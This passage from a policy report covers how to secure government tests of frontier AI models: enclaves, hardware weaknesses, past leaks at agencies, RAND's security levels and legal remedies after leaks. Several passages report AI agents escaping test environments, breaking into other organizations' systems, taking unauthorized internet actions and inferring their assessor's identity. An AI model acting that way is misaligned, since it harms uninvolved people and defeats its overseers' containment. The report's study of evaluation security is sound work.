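An enclave is best suited to tests that only involve asking the model questions. The deeper tests at Charnock and colleagues' upper two access levels are harder to run in one. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks.

**Internal states** are the numbers that a model calculates on its way to an answer. A model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers of 16 bits for every fragment of text, would produce 16 million bits per fragment. At 1 megabit per second, exporting the internal states behind a single answer of 1,000 fragments would take about four and a half hours. The analysis therefore has to run next to the model, and only its conclusions should leave the environment.

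Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has shown that this can work for a large model. It used an inspection tool from UK AISI on GLM-5.1, which ran in enclaves on eight AI chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma of Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform, report that the enclave slowed the model by 6.7 percent in ordinary use and 33.4 percent during inspection.

Most of the extra slowdown came from how the tool works. A computer's main processor normally records the sequence of operations an AI chip has to perform, then replays it with one instruction for each new fragment of text. The tool has to copy out internal states along the way, which it can't do during a replay, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions instead. In an enclave, the two chips must encrypt this traffic, which slows each exchange.

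The percentages leave out much of the delay, because they compare slow inspection inside an enclave with slow inspection outside it. In another set of timings that McCann-Sayles and Verma published, an ordinary run outside an enclave took 0.445 seconds and an inspection inside one took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long, a difference that an assessor with only 30 days would notice. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid some of the delay by using the slow method only for the layers under inspection.

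The slowdown is much smaller for ordinary questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of both fields, reports that it is less than 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost zero for one with 70 billion.

**Fine-tuning**, or training a model further, needs far more memory than running it. A common rule of thumb for full training is 16 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need about 200 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 13 to store its weights at one byte per parameter. Some methods need less memory because they train only a small add-on. Even so, Trask, Messing and colleagues leave enclaves that span many machines to future work, and the report on the 2024 pilot warns that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information about the model.

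An enclave would have a big advantage for fine-tuning because it can automatically delete the resulting model after the test. Nobody wants to keep a model that an assessor has trained to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer would still have to decide whether to allow training on data it can't see.

**Tests of AI agents** pose a different difficulty because an agent needs things to act on, such as files, websites or a network to attack. Every connection to the outside is a possible exit, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped from test environments in 2026. The assessor could put a simulated network inside the enclave, but it would have to be realistic enough to give useful results.

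An agent can also discover the assessor's secrets. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A developer that received the logs of such a test might learn a lot about the assessor even if the questions stayed hidden.

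Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a misbehaving model, because any change the model made to its surroundings would alter the hashes and halt the machine. The system calculates the hashes when the software loads, so this would only work if the enclave kept checking its software during the test. They explain that someone who can log in to a badly configured enclave can change the code after it loads.

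### Weaknesses of secure hardware

An attacker can fake an enclave's attestation if the secrets inside the chip leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys. Users also have to trust some of the manufacturer's low-level software, because they can't read or rebuild it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from older enclaves, for example by measuring side effects of the chip's activity or by deliberately causing errors. Manufacturers usually respond with updates, and each side can refuse to send its secrets to a machine that hasn't installed the updates.

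Physical access is a bigger concern for government testing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that chipmakers have favored speed over resistance to physical attack, so users have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines. A developer would therefore be much less comfortable with an enclave in an intelligence agency's building than with one in its own data center, since few organizations are better at attacking hardware. The assessor would worry that a developer hosting the enclave could extract the test questions. A cloud company that belongs to neither side would be a sensible compromise, although both would have to trust it.

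Mistakes in the surrounding software may be more common than flaws in the chip. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems in an enclave system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp. Eight were serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded some settings after it had calculated its fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to add harmful code without changing the fingerprint. The developer and the assessor should therefore pay for an independent review of the whole system before they put anything valuable into it.

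The hardware also restricts which developers can take part. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways to protect a model on AI chips. The chip can have its own enclave features, or a protected main processor can act as a bridge to a chip that lacks them. A developer whose chips lack these features would have to build the bridge or move its model to other hardware for the test.

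### Can technology reconcile deep access with secrecy?

Like Charnock and colleagues, Isaac and colleagues are optimistic, claiming that double-blind evaluations "eliminate" the old choice between exposing the questions and exposing the weights. Their optimism is mostly justified for fixed sets of questions. An enclave can keep the weights from the assessor and make it hard for the developer to learn the questions, while slowing the evaluation only a little. The remaining problems are mostly organizational. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing, and a 30-day test leaves little time for either. The assessor and developer could save time by approving a standard program once and reusing it for each new model.

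For deeper tests, the claim is reasonable but still unproven. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes an enclave with a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals from inside a model but not its weights. A controlled exit would limit how much they could extract. Pour Demain's trial suggests the computing is practical. But no developer is known to have tried such a design on a closed, leading model, and signals that reveal a lot about a model's behavior may also reveal something about its architecture.

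Technology helps least with hazardous findings, because a finding is what the assessor wants to take away. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff evaluated them, so any dangerous answer reached AVERI's computers in readable form. An assessor could avoid this by having a program grade the answers inside the enclave and export only the score, but outside reviewers would then have no transcripts to check for grading mistakes.

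The assessor could export the transcripts in encrypted form and split the key, so that two parties have to cooperate to open them. The developer shouldn't hold either half, because it could then block an investigation into its own model's bad result. An inspector general or a federally funded research center would be a better choice. A thief who broke into the assessor's computers would get only encrypted files, while an investigator with a good reason could still read the transcripts.

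## How assessors' own systems and staff have leaked

There appears to be no public case of a government assessor losing an AI model's weights. This is weak evidence that assessors would guard weights well, because they have seldom held a copy. Older agencies have held companies' secrets for decades, and hackers and dishonest employees have taken some of those secrets.

### Unpublished earnings at the SEC

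EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, publishes most of what it receives, but companies could also send it test filings to check that it would process the real ones. Some companies put their actual unpublished earnings in these test filings. In 2016 a hacker got past EDGAR's login controls and copied them. The SEC (2019) alleged that he passed them to traders, who traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million.

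SEC staff detected the intrusion in 2016 and promptly patched the flaw that had let the hacker in, according to ThinkAdvisor (2017). But the agency did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen files. Its chairman, Clayton (2019), recalled in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* that he first heard of the intrusion that month. The SEC told the public about the intrusion on September 20, about eleven months after the last trade.

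The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EDGAR System's Governance and Incident Handling Processes* (2018) made 14 recommendations. In January 2019 the SEC charged the hacker, six traders and two companies. A court entered a default judgment against the hacker and one trader in July 2021, according to the SEC.

The companies didn't need to send real earnings, since made-up numbers would have tested the system just as well. AI developers can avoid the same mistake by sending a substitute when an assessor wants to check that its software works. OpenMined's first enclave pilot, for example, used an old public model in place of Anthropic's.

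### Vaccine files at the European Medicines Agency

In 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, while it was reviewing the first Covid-19 vaccines. They got in through a staff member's account after bypassing the two-step login, according to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020). The agency noticed because someone was logging in to the account at unusual times. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) reports that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna later acknowledged that the intruders had accessed documents about their vaccines.

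The EMA disclosed the hack that December but did not name a culprit. It said the breach was limited to one computer application. Gizmodo relayed a Dutch newspaper's report, based on unnamed sources, that Russian hackers had been inside the agency's systems for more than a month. The same sources described a separate Chinese intrusion earlier that year, through a German university.

In January 2021 some of the documents appeared online, including confidential emails about how the agency was evaluating the vaccines. The EMA warned that the hackers had manipulated some of them in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. It later found that the individual emails were authentic, but the hackers had picked messages from different people's mailboxes, combined them and added their own titles.

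Someone could do the same with an AI assessor's files. A hacker could take an email in which two evaluators disagree about a score, remove the rest of the conversation, and make a safe model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. The EMA could point readers to its published assessments to correct the impression, but an assessor that publishes nothing could not, and it may be unable to release the full transcript because it is dangerous.

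### Security plans for chemical plants

The cybersecurity agency CISA helps the rest of the US government defend itself against hackers. In January 2024 somebody broke into one of its systems, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Plants with dangerous chemicals had used it to report how much they stored and how, where their security was weak, and what alarms and barriers they had. The system also held personal details of people the government had checked for terrorist ties.

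A terrorist could have used such files to choose a target, so they resemble hazardous findings more than trade secrets. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that the intruder installed a malicious program on the system's remote-access device and used the program several times over two days. CISA spotted suspicious activity on January 26, three days after the intrusion began, and took the system offline. Its investigators found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond the device or copied any data. The data was encrypted, and the intruder did not have access to the keys.

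CISA's technical defenses therefore seem to have held. But it did not warn the plants until June 20, nearly five months after it found the intruder, although officials had acknowledged the breach to reporters in March, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. CISA also had no contact details for the people it had vetted, so it asked the plants to notify them.

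CISA could also have kept fewer sensitive files. The law behind the chemical program had expired in July 2023, so the agency had kept the program's files for six months after it could no longer run the program. An AI assessor would be similarly tempted to keep a model after a test in case it wanted to run more tests.

### The NSA's hacking tools

The most harmful leak of a government's dangerous capabilities came from the NSA, which now leads the testing of covered frontier models. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of NSA hacking tools, including one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools, though some observers suspected an insider, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Shadow Brokers*.

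The NSA had warned Microsoft but not the public. Microsoft released a fix in March, a month before the group published the tool, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. But many organizations hadn't installed it by May 12, when criminals used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The attack disrupted at least 34 percent of the health service's trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments, according to the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator. Another destructive program, NotPetya, used the same tool in June.

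Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized the government for stockpiling software flaws that it often could not keep secret. The Shadow Brokers, the group that leaked the NSA's hacking tools, also publicly identified Jake Williams, a security expert who had not disclosed that he once worked in the agency's hacking unit, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

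The warning to Microsoft probably prevented much harm, because anyone who installed the March patch was protected against this tool. An assessor that suspects someone has stolen a method for bypassing a model's safeguards could also tell the developer immediately, without waiting to confirm the theft. A warning would help much less if the model's weights were stolen, because the developer cannot fix the thief's copy.

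### An insider at the FDA

Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the FDA, had access through his job to an internal system that tracked the agency's reviews of new drugs. For more than four years he used it to find out which drugs the FDA was about to approve or reject, then traded the companies' shares through accounts in the names of relatives and acquaintances. He gained about $3.7 million in profits and avoided losses. Investigators eventually put monitoring software on his work computer. He pleaded guilty in 2011 to securities fraud and making false statements, and a judge sentenced him in 2012 to five years in prison.

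Liang mostly used what he knew and did not need to disclose it, so the Trade Secrets Act, which covers only disclosure, would have fit his conduct poorly.

An official who tests AI models could profit in the same way. Google and Microsoft, which are publicly traded, have both agreed to let CAISI test their models. News that a major model had failed a safety test, or that the government would delay its release, might move the developer's share price. A limit on how much data can leave the test environment would not stop this, because the official only has to remember whether the model passed. Restrictions on share ownership would help, although Liang hid his trades by making them in other people's names. The assessor could also record who looks up each result and check whether they had a reason to.

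### When the AI system gets out

AI testing adds the risk that the model itself gets out of the test environment. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed misconfigured third-party evaluations in 2026. In Anthropic's case, agents had broken into other organizations' systems. UK AISI found that agents in its own July tests had taken unauthorized actions on the internet that affected real people and organizations.

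These containment failures don't show that anyone stole a developer's secrets. But if an agent can reach a stranger's server from a test environment, it may also be able to send out whatever it can read, including unpublished test questions or the developer's instructions to the model. The assessor's guards are also used to looking for a person trying to get in, whereas an agent starts inside with legitimate access, and the assessor may be testing it because it has strong hacking abilities.

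Misconfiguration is an ordinary cause of leaks, and standard precautions can address it. Before each test, someone who didn't build the test environment could try to reach the internet from inside it. The assessor could also use new passwords that work nowhere else and set an alarm that stops the test when an agent contacts an unexpected address.

### RAND's five security levels

The cases involve very different attackers, from a chemist with a password to what may have been a foreign intelligence service. RAND, an American research organization, published a scale in 2024 for describing which attackers a holder of model weights can withstand. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the report, which lists 38 ways to steal weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. (Irregular is an AI security company whose chief executive was one of the report's authors.)

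Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a type of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
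| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND groups insiders with criminals in SL3, even though insiders usually have far less money and skill, because defending against either group costs about the same. Liang, who only had to log in, belongs in SL3.

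The definitions are also more tentative at the highest level. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is only one that someone "could plausibly" claim would stop most of them. These are expert judgments, and nobody has measured how often thieves succeed against systems at each level.

Developers may not rank high on the scale either. The SL2 benchmark requires them to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, but a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their laptops. An assessor's copy is therefore not necessarily less safe than the original.

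Later work has tried to turn the top security level into something engineers can build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of a standard for AI data centers that is meant to be easy to update and to interfere with research as little as possible. An assessor that runs models in its own building could use parts of it, but the standard was designed around developers' needs.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

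RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a recipe for mixing training data. It explains that weights can stay on a few guarded servers, while an insight is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak in a casual conversation.

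A stolen training method can also stay useful longer than stolen weights, because a rival with the means to use it can apply it to every model it builds later. Better algorithms have been halving the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a good method can save a rival a lot of money. However, others may discover the method independently within weeks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights, drawing on the views of 20 experts. The experts worried most about spying through people, such as bribery, planted job applicants, and friendly questions at a conference. They thought that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. The list also includes suppliers with access to information and extra, less secure copies of sensitive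 data. A government assessor can pose both risks to a developer, because it can have similar access and keep its own copies.

The main defense is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. The report's levels for insights build on those for weights:

- At level 2, staff informally share sensitive research only with the teams that need it.
- At level 3, the organization has formal compartments, with lists of who may enter each one and software that enforces them. It also screens new staff and watches for unusual behavior.
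- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and employees face strict rules on foreign travel and remote work.
- At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. All work on the insights takes place in approved, isolated facilities, and the benchmark even includes living quarters on site.

A small assessor would struggle with this well before level 5. If CAISI put the secrets of each of its five developers in a separate compartment, it would need five groups of evaluators, each with its own experts in chemistry, biology and hacking. It would also lose much of the benefit of having evaluators who can compare models. As a compromise, it could let evaluators compare results across companies but share each company's training methods with only one or two people.

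Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assessor's internal AI assistant with broad access to files may reveal information from one compartment to somebody working in another. For example, an evaluator who asked the assistant why a model did badly might get an answer drawn from a rival developer's confidential memo.

The experts disagreed about whether soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were worth the cost. Those with a background in ordinary cybersecurity had doubts, while most of those from the intelligence world considered the measures essential against foreign states. How much protection an assessor needs depends on what it holds. An assessor that only sends questions to a model on the developer's servers and keeps the scores doesn't need a building secure enough to store the model's blueprints.

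### What federal security rules require

American agencies must follow a different scheme, under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). An agency first rates how much harm would follow if a system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each rating is low (limited harm), moderate (serious harm) or high (severe or catastrophic harm), and the highest of the three ratings normally sets the level for the whole system.

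That level determines the agency's starting list of protections from SP 800-53, a NIST catalog that covers areas such as logins, monitoring, staff screening and suppliers. The starting list has about 150 items at the low level and about 370 at the high level, and the agency can adjust it to its circumstances. A senior official has to accept the remaining risk before the system goes into use.

| | Federal baselines | RAND's levels |
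|---|---|---|
| Starting question | How much harm would a failure do? | Which attackers should the system stop? |
| Levels | Low, moderate, high | SL1 to SL5 |
| Legal force | Binding on federal agencies | None, unless a contract adopts them |
| What the level tells a developer | How seriously the agency takes a loss | What kind of thief should fail |

There is no simple conversion between the two. A "high" rating means that losing the data would be very harmful and that the agency must apply more protections. It doesn't mean that the system would withstand the world's best hackers. A developer therefore can't tell from the federal rating whether its weights would be safe from a foreign intelligence service.

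Agencies also fall short of the rules. In September 2016, while traders were profiting from the EDGAR theft, the SEC still had 26 unresolved information-security deficiencies, according to a finding by Congress's auditors cited by the law firm Hunton (2017). The intrusion into CISA's chemical system qualified as a "major incident" under FISMA because of the number of people and organizations whose data was at risk, even though there was no evidence that anyone had taken the data.

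Systems that handle classified information follow the separate, generally stricter rules for national security systems. Those rules would apply to the NSA's classified tests, but the Shadow Brokers affair shows that they don't guarantee security.

### What is known about CAISI and UK AISI

FISMA applies to CAISI because CAISI is part of NIST, which wrote the catalog of protections. When NIST announced the agreements with developers, it did not give the impact level of CAISI's systems or compare them with RAND's levels. For classified tests, CAISI can presumably use another agency's secure facilities. It would probably have to, since one well-protected building could cost more than CAISI's yearly budget.

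UK AISI has disclosed somewhat more about its weaknesses, including how much the OpenClaw agent found out about the institute during a test. British departments check important systems against a national cyber security framework, but outsiders cannot learn from these checks how UK AISI stores a developer's files or what kind of attacker it expects.

Assessors have good reasons not to publish detailed descriptions of their defenses. They could still show one privately to a developer about to hand over secrets, and an independent inspector could confirm it. The European Commission has asked developers how they protect their models from theft, and developers could reasonably ask their assessors the same question.

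### How much each extra copy adds

Suppose every organization with a copy of a model's weights has a 2 percent chance of losing them in any year, and the losses are independent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If only the developer has a copy, the yearly risk is 2 percent. If five others also have one, the chance that all six keep the weights safe is 0.98⁶, or about 88.6 percent, so the chance that at least one loses them is about 11.4 percent. Over five years, the risk would be about 45 percent with all six, compared with just under 10 percent for the developer alone.

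The result changes with the assumptions:

| Who holds the weights | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|
| One holder at 2% | 2% |
| Six independent holders at 2% each | 11.4% |
| Six holders at about 2% each, with half of each one's risk coming from a shared supplier | 6.8% |
| Six holders at 2% each, plus a shared supplier that adds a 1% risk of its own | 12.3% |
| Five holders at 2% and one at 10% | 18.6% |
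| One permanent holder, and five that each keep a copy for only 30 days | 2.8% |

In the third row, all six holders use the same cloud company, and half of each one's risk comes from that company. Their losses therefore tend to happen together, so fewer years contain a loss. This is better for a single model, because the first stolen copy does nearly all the damage. But if the supplier also stores other developers' models, a single break-in could expose all of them. The fourth row covers a supplier that adds a new risk instead of replacing part of an old one, for example because the holders all install the same remote-access device.

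Unequal security matters more. The holder at 10 percent accounts for over half the risk in the fifth row. Cutting that holder's risk to 2 percent would reduce the total from 18.6 to 11.4 percent, while halving the risk at each of the other five would reduce it only to about 14.4 percent. These figures may still understate the danger, because thieves choose their targets. A spy who wants a particular model will look for the holder with the worst defenses, so a developer gains little from guarding its own copy well if a contractor keeps the same file on an ordinary server.

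Deleting copies promptly makes the largest difference in the table. A copy that exists for 30 days has about one-twelfth of the yearly risk, or 0.17 percent, if the risk is spread evenly over the year. Five such copies add less than one percentage point to the developer's own 2 percent risk. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 has this benefit only if the assessor also deletes its copy, which the order does not require. If assessors work through an enclave or on the developer's servers, most of these extra copies are unnecessary.

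## What a developer can recover after a government leak

A developer whose secrets have leaked from a federal computer can usually only ask for money. It can sue the United States only where the government has consented to be sued. In practice, it would have to argue that the government took its property, a federal employee wronged it, or the government broke a contract. It can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide 2004 Edition Reverse FOIA* (2004) explains. It can't sue under Executive Order 14409 either, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

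### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on trade secrets involved Monsanto, a chemical company that had spent more than $23.6 million on safety and environmental data about its pesticides and given the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress then allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to use it when judging competitors' products.

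The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property if state law treats them as property, as Justice Blackmun explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Whether the government had taken Monsanto's secrets depended mainly on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted them. The law had changed twice, so the Court distinguished three periods:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? | Closest case in AI testing |
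|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about safety data | No | A developer sends an assessor a memo without getting a promise of secrecy |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | The EPA would not publish trade secrets that the company had marked, or use them for a competitor without its consent | Yes | A statute guarantees that the assessor will keep the memo secret |
| From October 1, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for some data, but the EPA could publish most safety data at any time | No, if the EPA followed these rules | The developer accepts terms that let the assessor publish certain results |

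The Trade Secrets Act already applied in the earliest period, but the Court said it didn't guarantee companies confidentiality, much less assure them that an agency wouldn't use the data internally. A developer that fears the NSA will use its model for hacking would therefore need a separate promise against such use.

For CAISI, the closest equivalent to the 1972 guarantee is probably the statute on cooperative research agreements, which prohibits the release of a company's confidential information. A developer whose agreement falls under that statute would have a fairly good argument for recovery. Executive Order 14409's vague reference to "appropriate" protections would support a much weaker one.

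Even a strong claim would not stop the government from publishing. Because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards, the Court said the trial judge should not have blocked the EPA from using or disclosing the data. (A reverse-FOIA suit is the better way to prevent an unlawful release.)

A taking must also result from an act that officials had authority to perform. Officials who break the law while carrying out their normal duties can still take property, according to Judge Bonilla in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2024). But a hacker who steals model weights from an agency isn't acting for the government, and an employee who sells them probably isn't either. A takings claim therefore best suits deliberate disclosure, such as a decision to publish developers' files.

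### Secrets that a government demands

Monsanto chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell pesticides. A company may have a stronger case if a government demands its secrets and offers little in return. In 1996 Massachusetts ordered tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general decided it would not be an unconstitutional taking.

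The companies sued before handing anything over, and in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) the federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order blocking the requirement. Two of the three judges agreed on the result but read the Monsanto decision differently. Judge Torruella weighed the companies' expectations, the economic harm and the character of the state's action. Some of the brands were worth billions of dollars. Competitors had tried and failed to work out each other's recipes by chemical analysis, and a list of ingredients by quantity would have made that much easier.

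Massachusetts argued that its law gave companies fair notice that their lists might become public. Torruella replied that a state can't abolish a property right just by announcing that it will no longer respect the right. The state's argument was also weak because the state offered the companies no substantial benefit in exchange, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002).

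A law that made AI developers hand over their training recipes for possible publication could face the same challenge, but a narrower law might survive. Torruella suggested that Massachusetts could perhaps disclose only the ingredients that created a health risk, and noted that Texas collected full lists but kept trade secrets confidential. A government could require developers to reveal known dangers but not how they built the model.

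The decision helps less with CAISI, because a developer that shares information voluntarily can't complain that the government forced it to.

### Information the government worked out itself

Vanda, a drug company, tested how far the Monsanto decision reaches. The FDA had rejected the company's proposed standards for how fast two of its drugs should dissolve and suggested others, which Vanda adopted. When generic manufacturers applied to sell copies, the FDA recommended the same standards to them. It also asked some of them about impurities and the size of the drug's crystals. Vanda claimed that the FDA had revealed Vanda's secrets.

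Judge Bonilla let the takings claim go ahead in 2024, but a year later the court ruled for the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the court reasoned that the government could not be accused of "taking information generated by a federal agency", that the generic companies could at least estimate the dissolution rates by testing the drugs themselves, and that Vanda had already revealed the rest in a patent application. Vanda appealed, and the case was still pending in late November 2026.

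If the ruling stands, a developer probably won't be able to claim for the loss of anything CAISI worked out by itself, such as a test score or a way around a safety filter. Suppose CAISI finds a flaw in one company's filter and suggests a repair, which the company adopts. If CAISI later recommends the same repair to a rival, the first company would have lost no property, though it would probably have preferred to keep the advantage. That seems good for the public, since both models would be safer.

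### Wrongful disclosure

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for certain wrongs that federal employees commit while doing their jobs. State law usually determines whether the employee did anything wrong. Before suing, the developer must file a claim with the agency, normally within two years.

In August 2000 the FDA approved Unithroid, a thyroid drug made by Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, a small company in New York. The next day the agency posted the company's manufacturing secrets on its website, including the order in which to combine the ingredients. The company noticed in December and demanded that the FDA remove them. The FDA took down some of the information on January 12 and the rest on January 23, five months after posting it.

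The company sued for more than $1.3 billion. The government relied on two exceptions in the act, which Judge Rogers discussed in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2005):

- **Discretionary decisions.** Nobody can sue over a decision that leaves an official a choice and involves considerations of public policy. Both sides seemed to accept that this exception did not cover the posting itself, because federal law prohibits officials from disclosing trade secrets. The government argued that the company's real complaint was about another decision, which let competitors keep selling unapproved versions of the drug for longer.
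- **Certain intentional wrongs.** The act lists wrongs for which people can't sue, including deceit and interference with contracts. The list doesn't include misuse of trade secrets or breach of confidence, so the company could sue over these whether the FDA had posted the information deliberately or by accident.

The trial judge had dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court in Washington allowed both claims about the disclosure to proceed. The court awarded no money, and the lawyer Petrillo pointed out in *Another View* (2005) that the company would still have to prove its losses at trial.

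That would not have been easy. The $1.3 billion estimate assumed that the company and one competitor would share 90 percent of the market, which could happen only if the FDA forced the unapproved drugs off the market. The FDA also said it had checked the competitors' applications and found that none used the secrets.

If a CAISI employee posted a developer's memo online by mistake, the developer could make much the same claim. A claim over a hack would be harder to win. The law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets, but even the federal security rules usually let them judge how much to spend on protecting a server, so the government would probably argue that its spending was a discretionary decision. The developer's best reply would be that an employee ignored a specific order, such as a deadline for installing a software update.

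The act also doesn't cover harm caused by independent contractors. If a private testing firm lost the weights, the developer would normally have to sue the firm, which might be far too small to pay for the damage.

### Breach of contract

Contract claims against the government usually go to the Court of Federal Claims, which also hears large takings claims. To prove a contract, a company must show that both sides intended to make one, that each gave something in return, that the offer and acceptance were clear, and that the official involved had actual authority to bind the government.

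Vanda argued that it had an implied contract with the FDA to keep its applications secret. Bonilla rejected this because the law required Vanda to apply for approval, and any duty of secrecy came from statutes and regulations. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company called Airborne Data had sent an agency an unsolicited proposal that contained trade secrets and restricted their use. The agency used the proposal to invite bids from other companies, and the courts held that it had broken an implied contract.

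Voluntary AI testing falls between these cases. The developer isn't legally required to take part, but it also isn't trying to sell the government anything. If someone with authority signed a written nondisclosure clause, the developer wouldn't need to rely on an implied contract. An evaluator's emailed promise to keep a memo private probably wouldn't be enough.

A nondisclosure clause doesn't always entitle a company to damages. In *Higbie v. United States* (2015), a State Department employee claimed that the government had broken a promise to keep a mediation confidential. The federal appeals court that hears such cases held that he couldn't get damages, because the agreement did not suggest that either side expected to pay money for a breach. A memorandum of understanding could have the same problem, and many say that they create no legal obligations.

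A cooperative research agreement is a more promising basis for recovery. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had breached such an agreement by revealing a company's proprietary information to competitors. CAISI has this type of agreement with OpenMined, but its agreements with the five developers may be of a different type and may limit damages.

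A contract can also cover losses that the other claims leave out. It could protect results that CAISI produced itself, or make the government liable if it failed to guard a server as the contract required.

### What money cannot repair

A court can order the government to pay for a leak, but it can't retrieve weights that a foreign intelligence service has copied. The payment would also come late, probably after the AI model was obsolete. After the FDA posted the Unithroid secrets, more than four and a half years passed before the appeal court ruled that the company could sue over them.

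A developer can also lose its claim by waiting too long. Companies have six years to bring a takings or contract claim in the Court of Federal Claims, normally counted from the disclosure. Vanda was five months late with its claim about one competitor. It said it had learned of the disclosure only from a FOIA response in 2023, but Bonilla ruled that it could have asked earlier. The court can start the period later if the government hid what it did or the company had no way of knowing. That might help a developer whose secrets leaked from a classified system, but courts apply the exception strictly.

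The size of the loss is especially hard to prove for an unreleased model, which has no sales record. Suppose a developer expected a new training method to keep it ahead of its rivals for six months and earn an extra $100 million a month. If a leak cut that lead to four months, the developer would claim $200 million. The government's expert might answer that a rival would have discovered the method after four months anyway, so the leak cost the developer nothing. The court would have to choose between these forecasts. A thief who keeps the method secret may also leave no evidence that anyone has used it.

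People hurt by a leaked hazardous finding would have an even weaker case. Someone poisoned with the help of a leaked transcript has no contract with the assessor and has lost no trade secret. They could sue under the Tort Claims Act, but would have to overcome the exception for discretionary decisions and show that the government was legally responsible for harm a criminal caused. The act also excludes injuries suffered abroad, so the English hospitals that WannaCry disrupted could not have used it to sue the NSA.

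### Does liability make agencies careful?

The threat of a lawsuit still gives an agency some reason to protect secrets. Officials may have to hand over internal emails and explain their mistakes under oath. They also have a reason to act quickly after a leak, since the damages may grow each day the information stays online. The FDA took 36 days to remove all the Unithroid secrets after the company complained.

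A permanent Treasury fund pays most judgments against the United States, so a billion-dollar award might leave CAISI's $10 million budget untouched. This weakens CAISI's financial incentive to prevent leaks. CAISI would probably worry more about other developers no longer giving it their models than about damages.

Liability could also make an assessor too cautious. Bonilla worried that if Vanda owned the standards the FDA had suggested, the agency might no longer be able to give other manufacturers similar help. An AI assessor might likewise hesitate to warn several developers about a flaw their models share, for fear of a lawsuit. Congress could reduce this fear by specifying in advance what an assessor may pass on. The Congressional Research Service suggests a similar approach for future drug applications, so that companies would know before submitting anything how much confidentiality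 to expect.

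## The terms developers would want before granting deep access

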